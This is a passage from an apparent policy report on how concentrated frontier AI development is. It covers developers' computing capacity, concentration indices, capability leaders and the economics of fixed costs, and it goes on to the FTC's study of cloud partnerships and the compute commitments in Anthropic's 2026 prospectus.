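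The level of the threshold matters as much as the definition. At $100 million a year, Birch would qualify on its training run alone, but so might a carmaker working on self-driving, unless the law covered only foundation model developers. At $1 billion, Birch would qualify only if its salaries and experiments exceeded $700 million. Legislators could avoid relying on either number by keeping the 10²⁶ test for frontier models and applying the heavier duties to any frontier developer with high revenue or high spending. That would cover Birch but not the carmaker. It would still leave out Alder and any company that deliberately stayed just under 10²⁶, so anyone most concerned about those cases has reason to prefer a test based only on the company, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

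None of these company tests would cover Cedar. A threshold low enough to include a business that spends $6.7 million on training would also include many ordinary software companies. If Cedar's model did inherit dangerous abilities from Birch's, the Commission's power of designation is the only provision in these four laws that clearly lets officials act on the abilities themselves. To use it, the Commission would first have to find out about them.

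## How few developers build frontier models, and why so few?

A law aimed at companies is easier to enforce when it covers only a few. Three developers have led on capability since 2023, and five American developers probably have the most computing capacity for AI. But in August 2026 about ten developers had models no more than a year behind the best, and the leaders compete hard with one another.

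### Computing capacity

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. It estimates how much computing capacity five developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The five include Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which are the AI labs inside Google and Meta, and SpaceXAI, which is Elon Musk's former xAI and is now part of SpaceX.

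The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI compares each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
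| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10.0% |

All five could easily train a model above the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The model from Birch, the imaginary company, takes twice that many operations to train. OpenAI's whole fleet could do that in a little over three days, and SpaceXAI's in less than ten.

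Developers rarely publish a list of their chips, so Epoch AI has to infer the totals from other evidence. The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales, with a delay for installation, and calculates how much computing that much power would support. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, gave a total of 1.64 million, close to the first.

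For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. This estimate may be biased because OpenAI is a rival. It also doesn't fit well with reported spending, since 1.4 gigawatts is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, while Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. The difference may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

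Google and Meta own many chips but don't disclose how many their AI labs use. Epoch estimated that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, 69% of which were in operation. Google's finance chief had said that the cloud business used about half of the company's machine-learning capacity. Epoch made an informed guess at DeepMind's share of each half and estimated that it used 46% of the operating chips, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%. The estimate for Meta depends on a similar guess about how many chips the company uses to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Either OpenAI or DeepMind may therefore have had the most capacity, but SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

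### What a concentration index adds

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares. It is close to zero when there are many small companies and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. For the five developers:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

The Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, part of the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, classifies a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Lawyers still treat those guidelines as current in Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The index stays above that threshold despite the uncertainty in Epoch's estimates. It would be about 2,450 with DeepMind at the top of its range and the others at their central estimates.

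The index could not have fallen below the threshold, however, because five companies of equal size score 2,000 and any inequality raises the score. The calculation also overstates the concentration because it leaves out every other developer. If five more developers had 200,000 H100-equivalents each, the index over all ten would be about 1,680, which is below the threshold.

The guidelines also call for shares of a product in a defined market, whereas computing capacity is an input to the developers' product. A company could have a lot of capacity and few customers. The agencies may instead count the significant competitors. According to the guidelines, this is most useful when shares are hard to measure or when there is a gap between the main competitors and smaller rivals. Shares are hard to measure here, so a count of capable developers is probably more informative than the index.

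### The rest of the world's computing power

The five developers do not control most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the worldwide total at about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, assuming new chips take three months to install. The September estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million, about 38% of that total. If installation takes six months, the worldwide total falls to 12 million and the five have roughly half, though the longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta.

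Much of the remainder probably goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models, and systems for recommending videos, generating images or studying biology. If the index covered all 16 million H100-equivalents, the five developers would contribute only about 325 points. Even if just twenty users shared the rest equally, the total would be a little over 500. But that figure would understate concentration among frontier developers, because it would include chips used for unrelated purposes, such as choosing Instagram posts.

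Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is about 1 million H100-equivalents, less than any of the leading US hyperscalers (companies with very large fleets of data centres) owns. The Chinese share has been falling. The estimate leaves out chips smuggled past US export controls and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling may be significant, since one estimate for 2024 exceeded 100,000 chips, but China would need millions of smuggled chips to approach the American total.

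### Who leads on capability

Computing capacity is only an input. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures what models can do by combining the results of many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's published scores, 18 models held the record in turn between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two.

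Anthropic and OpenAI lead in late 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Epoch AI tried both models and four others on its own staff's work that month, in a report listed in its *Our latest work*.

The number of other developers at the frontier depends on how far behind the leaders they may be. The scores of models released by August 2, 2026 give these counts:

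| Test | Number | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the best model | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Has held the record since March 2023 | 3 | Those two and Google DeepMind |
| Within 14 points of the best model, about a year's progress | 10 | Those three, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and Z.ai |
| Above the original GPT-4 | 14 | Those ten, Microsoft, MiniMax, Mistral and Nvidia |

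The third test is close to Brundage and colleagues' definition. By that standard there were about ten frontier developers, twice as many as in Epoch's estimates of computing capacity. The fourth test is a fixed standard, like the sense of "frontier" based on danger.

Four of the ten developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai) are Chinese, though Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored slightly higher than the best models that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had released by then, although the margins of error overlap, so the exact order means little. A developer can evidently come close to the frontier with much less computing power than the leaders have. Staying in front seems to take far more, and only three companies have reached that position.

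### High fixed costs

The standard economic explanation for the small number of leaders starts with the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, distinguish the large fixed cost of pretraining a model, a smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each area of use, and a low cost of running it for each customer. A developer pays the fixed costs once, however many people use the model, so its average cost falls as it gains users:

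average cost = fixed cost ÷ quantity sold + cost of each unit

Two of their figures show how large the effect can be. Google spent an estimated $130 million on computing for Gemini Ultra's final training run in 2023, and in 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o's output, which is thought to be close to the cost of producing them. A developer with both of those costs would need to charge $14 per 100,000 tokens to break even if it sold 10 million such batches, but only $1.13 if it sold a billion. A smaller rival with an equally good model would therefore lose money at the larger company's price.

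Foundation models also benefit from economies of scope, which means making several products together costs less than making each separately. A developer can sell the same model to programmers, travel companies and hospitals. A company that builds a model only for hospitals has to recover the whole cost from them.

Developers' accounts for 2025 show the advantage of size. Epoch AI collected figures for Anthropic from press reports, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from their stock listing documents.

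| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, January to September | Z.ai, January to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Computing for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Computing for inference | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Research and training computing per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |

Anthropic spent far more on research and training than the other two, but its revenue more than covered that spending. Z.ai spent almost seven times its revenue on research and training. A small developer can keep spending at that rate only while investors are willing to fund it.

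The table also suggests that running a model costs more than Korinek and Vipra's account implies. Anthropic spent 60 cents of every dollar of revenue on inference, and OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity for inference in 2025. Each new customer therefore adds a substantial cost, unlike a new user of ordinary software. Large developers still have an advantage, but it is smaller than the $14 and $1.13 in the example suggest.

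The fixed cost is also much larger than the price of the final training run. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments and other research, and Epoch found a similar pattern at other developers. A newcomer that knew exactly how to train a leading model could skip many of those experiments, which may help explain how smaller developers get close to the frontier. A company trying to advance the frontier has to pay for failed experiments too.

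### Rising costs and a growing market

High fixed costs limit the number of companies that a market can support. If customers pay developers a total of $20 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, that could cover the fixed costs of ten developers if each spends $2 billion, but only two if each spends $10 billion. When fixed costs rise faster than the market grows, some companies have to leave.

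Fixed costs have risen very quickly. Researchers had found scaling laws, regular relationships between training compute and a model's performance, which made large investments less risky. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the training compute of leading models had grown about fourfold a year over 15 years, while spending on it had only roughly tripled each year because chips became cheaper. In 2024, they could not tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

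Figures from 2026 suggest that revenue has kept up with spending on computing, at least for the two leaders. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Its revenue also tripled, from an annual rate of $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion in August 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's revenue grew even faster, from an annual rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

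Most other developers have not had that kind of growth. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A larger market doesn't help a third or fourth developer much if most of the new customers go to the first two.

Even leaders such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside money. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is larger than its annualized revenue in August. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's plans for new infrastructure, and lenders had arranged much of it before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits, but a new developer has to persuade investors and banks to risk tens of billions of dollars before it has many customers.

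### Chips, data and staff

Even a company with enough money may not be able to buy chips quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an early 2024 estimate that Nvidia sold 98% of data-centre graphics processors, and several other steps in making advanced chips depend on near-monopolies. Demand still exceeded supply in April 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even the nearly $700 billion hyperscalers were expected to invest that year would not meet it. By June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that they would invest $770 billion. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, though chips usually become cheaper to use over time.

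A chip shortage favors companies that ordered early or can outbid others, so it probably protects the leading developers more than it hurts them. The shortage may ease, since in the third quarter of 2026 alone Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

Data is a smaller obstacle, but it also favors large companies. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra expected developers to run out of high-quality public text soon, which would make private collections more valuable. Google can train on YouTube videos, Meta on Facebook and Instagram posts, and SpaceXAI on posts from X. Other websites have stopped developers from collecting their text. By one count, 79% of US news sites blocked the program that OpenAI used for this. Developers that lack data can have models generate it, but they then need more computing power.

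Experienced staff are scarce because learning to build these models takes years. Researchers like to work where there is plenty of computing power and other good researchers, so a newcomer usually has to pay a premium to hire people away from the leaders. Heavy spending has helped Meta compete but has not put it in the lead. In 2025 it spent $15 billion on a deal to hire the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and recruited heavily from rival labs. By July 2026 its best model was about eight points behind the record, or roughly seven months at the index's recent pace.

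### Feedback from users and from models

Search engines and social networks also had high fixed costs, and many of those markets ended up with one dominant company. Korinek and Vipra ask whether the market for foundation models could "tip" in the same way. One of the main causes of tipping is much weaker for foundation models. People join a social network because their friends use it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up.

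Users' conversations with a model give its developer data that can improve the next model, which then attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra don't consider this data the main source of improvement, and they cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that the feedback from data need not favor the leader. If each extra batch of data helps less than the one before, a company that is behind gains more from new data than one that already has plenty.

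They also expected users' habits to protect whichever company was ahead. Habit may well keep people on a chatbot they know, but it did not prevent Anthropic from overtaking OpenAI in revenue in 2026.

Another kind of feedback, in which AI models help build their successors, could be more powerful. Models now do part of this work, so a company with the best internal model may improve it faster than its rivals can improve theirs. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that AI was writing more than a quarter of Google's new code. By October 2026, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, measured at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. In the extreme case, one developer would get so far ahead that no rival could catch up.

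There is no clear sign so far that using AI for research has let one leading developer pull ahead of the others. OpenAI held the record on Epoch's index for most of the period from September 2024 to the spring of 2026, but Google DeepMind took it twice and Anthropic took it in June. All the leading developers are using their own models for research, so this may speed them all up without putting any one of them ahead. It may also widen their lead over everyone else.

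### Vertical integration

Google is vertically integrated, which means it owns several stages of production. It designs chips, runs data centres, collects data from its own services, trains models and puts them into products such as Gmail. Epoch roughly estimates that Google pays less than half as much for its computing as a developer that rents Nvidia chips from a cloud provider, partly because it doesn't pay that provider's profit margin.

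Customers can benefit if an integrated company passes on its savings. But the company may also refuse to sell its rivals chips, data or access to customers, or sell them only on bad terms. OpenAI and Anthropic are exposed to this risk because they rent almost all of their computing capacity, some of it from companies with competing models.

Vertical integration has not been decisive so far. At the end of 2025, Google had more computing power than any other company, as well as its own chips and huge collections of data. Yet its best model in early August 2026 was almost eight points behind Anthropic's. The two leading companies at that time both rented most of their chips.

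### Few developers, strong competition

A market can have few companies and still be very competitive. Korinek and Vipra revised their view on this. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, they counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4.

Their count came from LMSYS, a public leaderboard on which users compare two models' answers without a fixed test. The top models were very close. OpenAI's had a 37-point lead over Google's, which means that users would prefer its answer about 55% of the time:

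1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−37/400)) ≈ 0.553

Epoch's scores suggest a slower spread. By the same date, only six developers, including OpenAI, had a model on its list that scored higher than the original GPT-4. The list doesn't include every model, which explains some of the difference. Users may also find it hard to tell good models apart on everyday requests, while benchmarks include harder problems that separate them. Still, the number of developers rose from one to six in little more than a year.

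xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) record also suggests that the leaders could be challenged. Musk founded the company in March 2023, and 17 months later it had a model in the top three on the leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra concluded that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. That amount has since risen a great deal, and so has the number of chips. SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet of the five at the end of 2025, but its 615,000 H100-equivalents exceeded the total of about 386,000 that OpenAI had a year earlier.

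Falling prices were another sign of competition. OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text with its leading models by 92% over about 20 months. Korinek and Vipra compared the market to Bertrand competition, an economic model in which companies with nearly identical products undercut one another until the price only just covers the cost of serving one more customer. The pressure may have eased a little by 2025. Anthropic kept about 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for inference, although its total spending was still more than twice its revenue.

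The evidence supports the claim that few companies can lead, but it doesn't show that the leaders face little competition from one another. The number of developers determines how many companies a regulator has to supervise, while the strength of competition has more effect on the prices customers pay, and perhaps on how long a developer will delay a release for more testing.

Strong competition may itself reduce the number of frontier developers. If prices cover only the cost of serving customers, nobody recovers the cost of training, and companies with less patient investors run out of money. In many digital markets, companies lost money for years until only a few survived and could raise prices. Korinek and Vipra saw early signs of this in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a license. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept,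 and Google made one with Character.ai.

Anthropic and OpenAI may also take a growing share of the world's computing power. Together they used an estimated 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Epoch calculated that if they started at 20% and their capacity grew a third faster each year than the world total, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. As less capacity remained for them to take over from other users, they could keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if worldwide AI investment, already approaching $1 trillion a year, more than doubled annually.

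## How much do these developers depend on three cloud providers?

In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI rented its computing power mainly from Microsoft, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Each of these suppliers had also invested in the developer it served. Both developers have since signed contracts with many more suppliers, and the old partnerships have loosened.

### The partnerships of 2023 and 2024

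*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gives the fullest account of the early partnerships. The FTC is a US agency for competition and consumer protection. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions about their business, even when it isn't investigating a suspected offence. In January 2024 it used this power to order Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI and Anthropic to provide their partnership agreements, internal papers on the reasons for them, and analyses of their effect on competition. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff published the report in January 2025.

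Because staff had to protect business secrets, they often attribute a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it, and a term in one contract may be missing from the others. They also took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. The sums of money in the study come from press reports and company announcements:

| Partnership | Invested in the developer | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
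|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investments add up to $24.3 billion. The investors were due to get much of that money back as payment for computing, which staff called circular spending. Anthropic had promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in Anthropic.

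Investing in a developer that spends the money on the investor's own cloud limits the investor's risk. If a cloud provider invests $4 billion and the developer spends $4 billion on the provider's servers, the provider gets its cash back as revenue and keeps its shares. It still has to pay for the servers, but if the developer fails, it can resell the capacity or use it itself, as one provider noted in an internal document. Internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although at least one company had claimed publicly that they were separate decisions. One provider listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

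The providers also stood to profit if the developers succeeded. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. According to press reports, all three partnerships also included revenue sharing. Some of the companies' documents discussed the possibility of a provider eventually buying its partner outright, though not every company liked the idea.

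The providers' formal control over the developers was weaker. At least one agreement let a provider's executives advise the developer, and at least one required the developer to give advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards. Staff found that the providers varied in how they used these rights.

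Exclusivity probably mattered more from day to day. OpenAI had used Microsoft as its only cloud provider since 2019. In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those it sold through its own API, so it could not attract customers to the API with earlier releases or much better versions.

Developers also received discounts on computing from their cloud partners. Some were much larger than certain advertised discounts, although staff could not compare them with those that other large customers negotiate privately. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. In return, providers got access to the developers' models, training methods and financial data, and the partners planned to design chips together. At least one provider regarded its partnership as a "bridge" to building frontier models itself, while at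 least one saw it as a substitute for its own research because it saw no sense in paying for the same work twice.

Staff ended with possible effects to watch. Providers might hold back computing power from their partners' rivals or use what they learned to build competing products, and developers might find it hard to change provider. The study did not show that any of this had happened.

The commissioners disagreed about this last part, the discussion of possible effects. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) dissents from it, citing concerns that her colleague Andrew Ferguson had set out separately. Ferguson joined her statement. Holyoak supported the rest of the study, which in her view left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play a significant role in how AI products and markets develop. She also suggested that the commission might examine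 whether contracts between cloud providers and developers restrict free speech in consumer products. Since even the dissenters accepted the contract terms, these are fairly solid evidence, but the predictions about competition are not. Britain's competition authority opened inquiries into both of Anthropic's partnerships and later closed them.

### How the partnerships changed

Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's models ended in April 2026, so OpenAI can license them to Microsoft's competitors. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, more than three and a half times what Microsoft had invested by the time of the FTC study. Anthropic signed a cloud contract with Microsoft in November 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

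Microsoft then became a shareholder in Anthropic as well. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also sold $26 billion in shares privately to six of its business partners. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists the six as Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Amazon and Microsoft have thus each invested, or promised to invest, in both leading developers. Google has its own lab and a large stake in Anthropic.

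Amazon and Google have kept investing too. By October 2026 Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Their combined investment is roughly four times the total for the two companies in the FTC study. They have promised up to $35 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Amazon owns about 9% of Anthropic and Google at least 6.6%. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of notes that could convert into 1.84 billion shares, worth about $150 billion at the offering price of $83. Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap.

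These stakes carry almost no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that has no voting rights except where the law requires them. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Google and Amazon hold these shares. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic also needs a cloud provider's money less urgently than it did in 2023. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before the share sale. Any power Amazon or Google has over Anthropic comes mostly from what they supply and sell.

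### What Anthropic has promised to buy

When Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026, it left the total of its purchasing commitments blank. An amendment on November 2 put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). A further amendment on November 10 raised it to $900.9 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and some payments run until 2045. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

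The prospectus also describes each of the largest contracts. The table follows the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, except that it uses the higher figure from November 2 for Google.

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leases on Google-designed chips | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | Only after a default |
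| Google | Google-designed chips in the cloud | About $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, partly on Amazon's own chips | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips in the cloud | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
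| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly; $34.9 billion depends on Lambda securing a building |

The $900.9 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to spend under agreements without fixed amounts. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, most of this is $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's chips, from Google and other suppliers, and more than $20 billion for chips from AMD.

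Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $276 billion, or about 31%, of the $895.4 billion in commitments. The share rises to 49% if it includes the Broadcom leases, which are for chips that Google designed. Almost a third of all the commitments are for either Google's cloud or these chips, with less than half of that money going to Google's cloud. These percentages are approximate because some of the amounts are minimums and SpaceXAI's is a maximum.

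The contracts also differ greatly in length, so the totals are a poor guide to how much Anthropic will rely on each supplier in the next few years. Once SpaceXAI delivers all the promised capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will owe it about $3.1 billion a month. Spread evenly over their terms, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft would be about $1.4 billion, $0.9 billion and $0.6 billion a month, or $2.9 billion in total. Actual payments to these three will start lower and may end up well above the minimums. Even so, in 2027 Anthropic could be paying SpaceXAI, which had no contract with it before May 2026, about as much as it must pay the three cloud providers combined.

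### Which contracts bind

Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimums whether or not it uses the computers. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investment firm's note, estimates that roughly $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion either can be ended by one of the parties or still depends on some condition, which leaves about three-quarters of the total firm. If demand for Claude fell sharply, Anthropic could end its SpaceXAI contract within months but would owe Amazon money until 2036. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

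Long contracts also protect the customer. Broadcom cannot cancel its leases either, except after a default, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which describes an earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the easiest for either company to end, because both can leave with 90 days' notice.

A developer that rented computing power month to month to avoid depending on any one supplier would find it hard to compete on cost. Anthropic usually books computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand outgrew what it had booked, and in the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity at much higher prices. That spending and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million.

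### Suppliers that are also rivals

In the prospectus, Anthropic describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms and could favor their own models, and that moving its work to other providers would be slow and expensive. These concerns are close to those that divided the FTC commissioners. But they are only warnings, and companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic does not report that a cloud provider has cut off its computing power to help a competing model.

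Anthropic increasingly relies on the three cloud providers to reach customers. A business can buy access to Claude through its existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

The fees have grown too. For 2025, Reuters calculated that the cloud platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar of sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to sales partners of all kinds were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. That increase equals about a third of the roughly $7.8 billion in sales that came through the clouds, although other partners received some of the increase. Anthropic argues that the arrangement lets it reach customers it couldn't easily reach alone, which is plausible given how fast its revenue has grown.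 But a customer who buys Claude through Amazon can switch to another model on Amazon's platform without opening a new account.

SpaceXAI is a more direct competitor, since it trains its own frontier models. SpaceX said in its May prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two data centre sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026). The first contract was worth $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By October the two companies had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. SpaceX has a strong reason to keep such a large customer, but it could take the chips back after three months if it needed them more for its own models.

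Anthropic has tried to reduce these risks in two ways. It has written software that spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it easier to use another supplier when one falls short. It is also setting up Anthropic Direct, a plan described in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, in which outside companies provide the land, electricity and day-to-day running of a data centre. Anthropic then leases the capacity without going through a cloud provider that competes with it.

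Some leases outside the big clouds are large. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites a 20-year lease with the data centre company TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. That is more than a quarter of the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic at the end of 2025.

### Owning, renting and using

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but does not capture every chip. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which are based on peak speeds that may differ from speeds in practice. Such errors would affect the size of the share more than its rise, unless the mix of chips changed considerably.

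The 71% is a share of chip ownership, so it doesn't measure how much capacity the hyperscalers rent to frontier developers. If Microsoft buys a chip and rents it to OpenAI, the chip counts towards Microsoft's share of ownership and OpenAI's share of use. OpenAI is one of the largest users but would hardly appear in a list of owners. Meta is on the list mainly because it buys chips for its own models, posts and advertisements. The 71% also includes two companies besides the three largest cloud providers.

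Dependence on a cloud provider is mainly a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind competes with Google's other divisions and cloud customers for computing capacity, but it does not rent from another company. Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI also belong to companies with large amounts of their own computing hardware.

Leasing has further complicated who owns the chips. A lender or investment fund can set up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, that borrows money, buys chips and leases them to a developer. Forkast reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged $71 billion of debt for Anthropic's chip leases in this way, with Broadcom guaranteeing part of the chips' later value. Investors then own the chips, another company may run the building, and Anthropic decides what to compute, without any of them having to be a cloud provider.

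### Do three cloud providers still describe the market?

In early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic largely depended on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with each developer relying on one or two of the three for both money and computers. Anthropic's sales through intermediaries still largely depend on these companies, which also remain among the largest owners of AI chips. Anthropic will depend on them much less for future computing, because more than two-thirds of the money it has committed will go to other companies.

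OpenAI has moved in the same direction, though there is less evidence because it has not published a prospectus. Its main infrastructure plan, Stargate, has a $500 billion budget, which OpenAI expects to share with the cloud company Oracle and two investors, SoftBank and MGX. It also rents from CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specialises in Nvidia chips. Oracle is on Epoch's list of hyperscalers, so its growth would give developers more choice of supplier without reducing the hyperscalers' share of the world's chips. Growth at CoreWeave, SpaceX, Nscale or Lambda would reduce that share if they own the chips they rent out.

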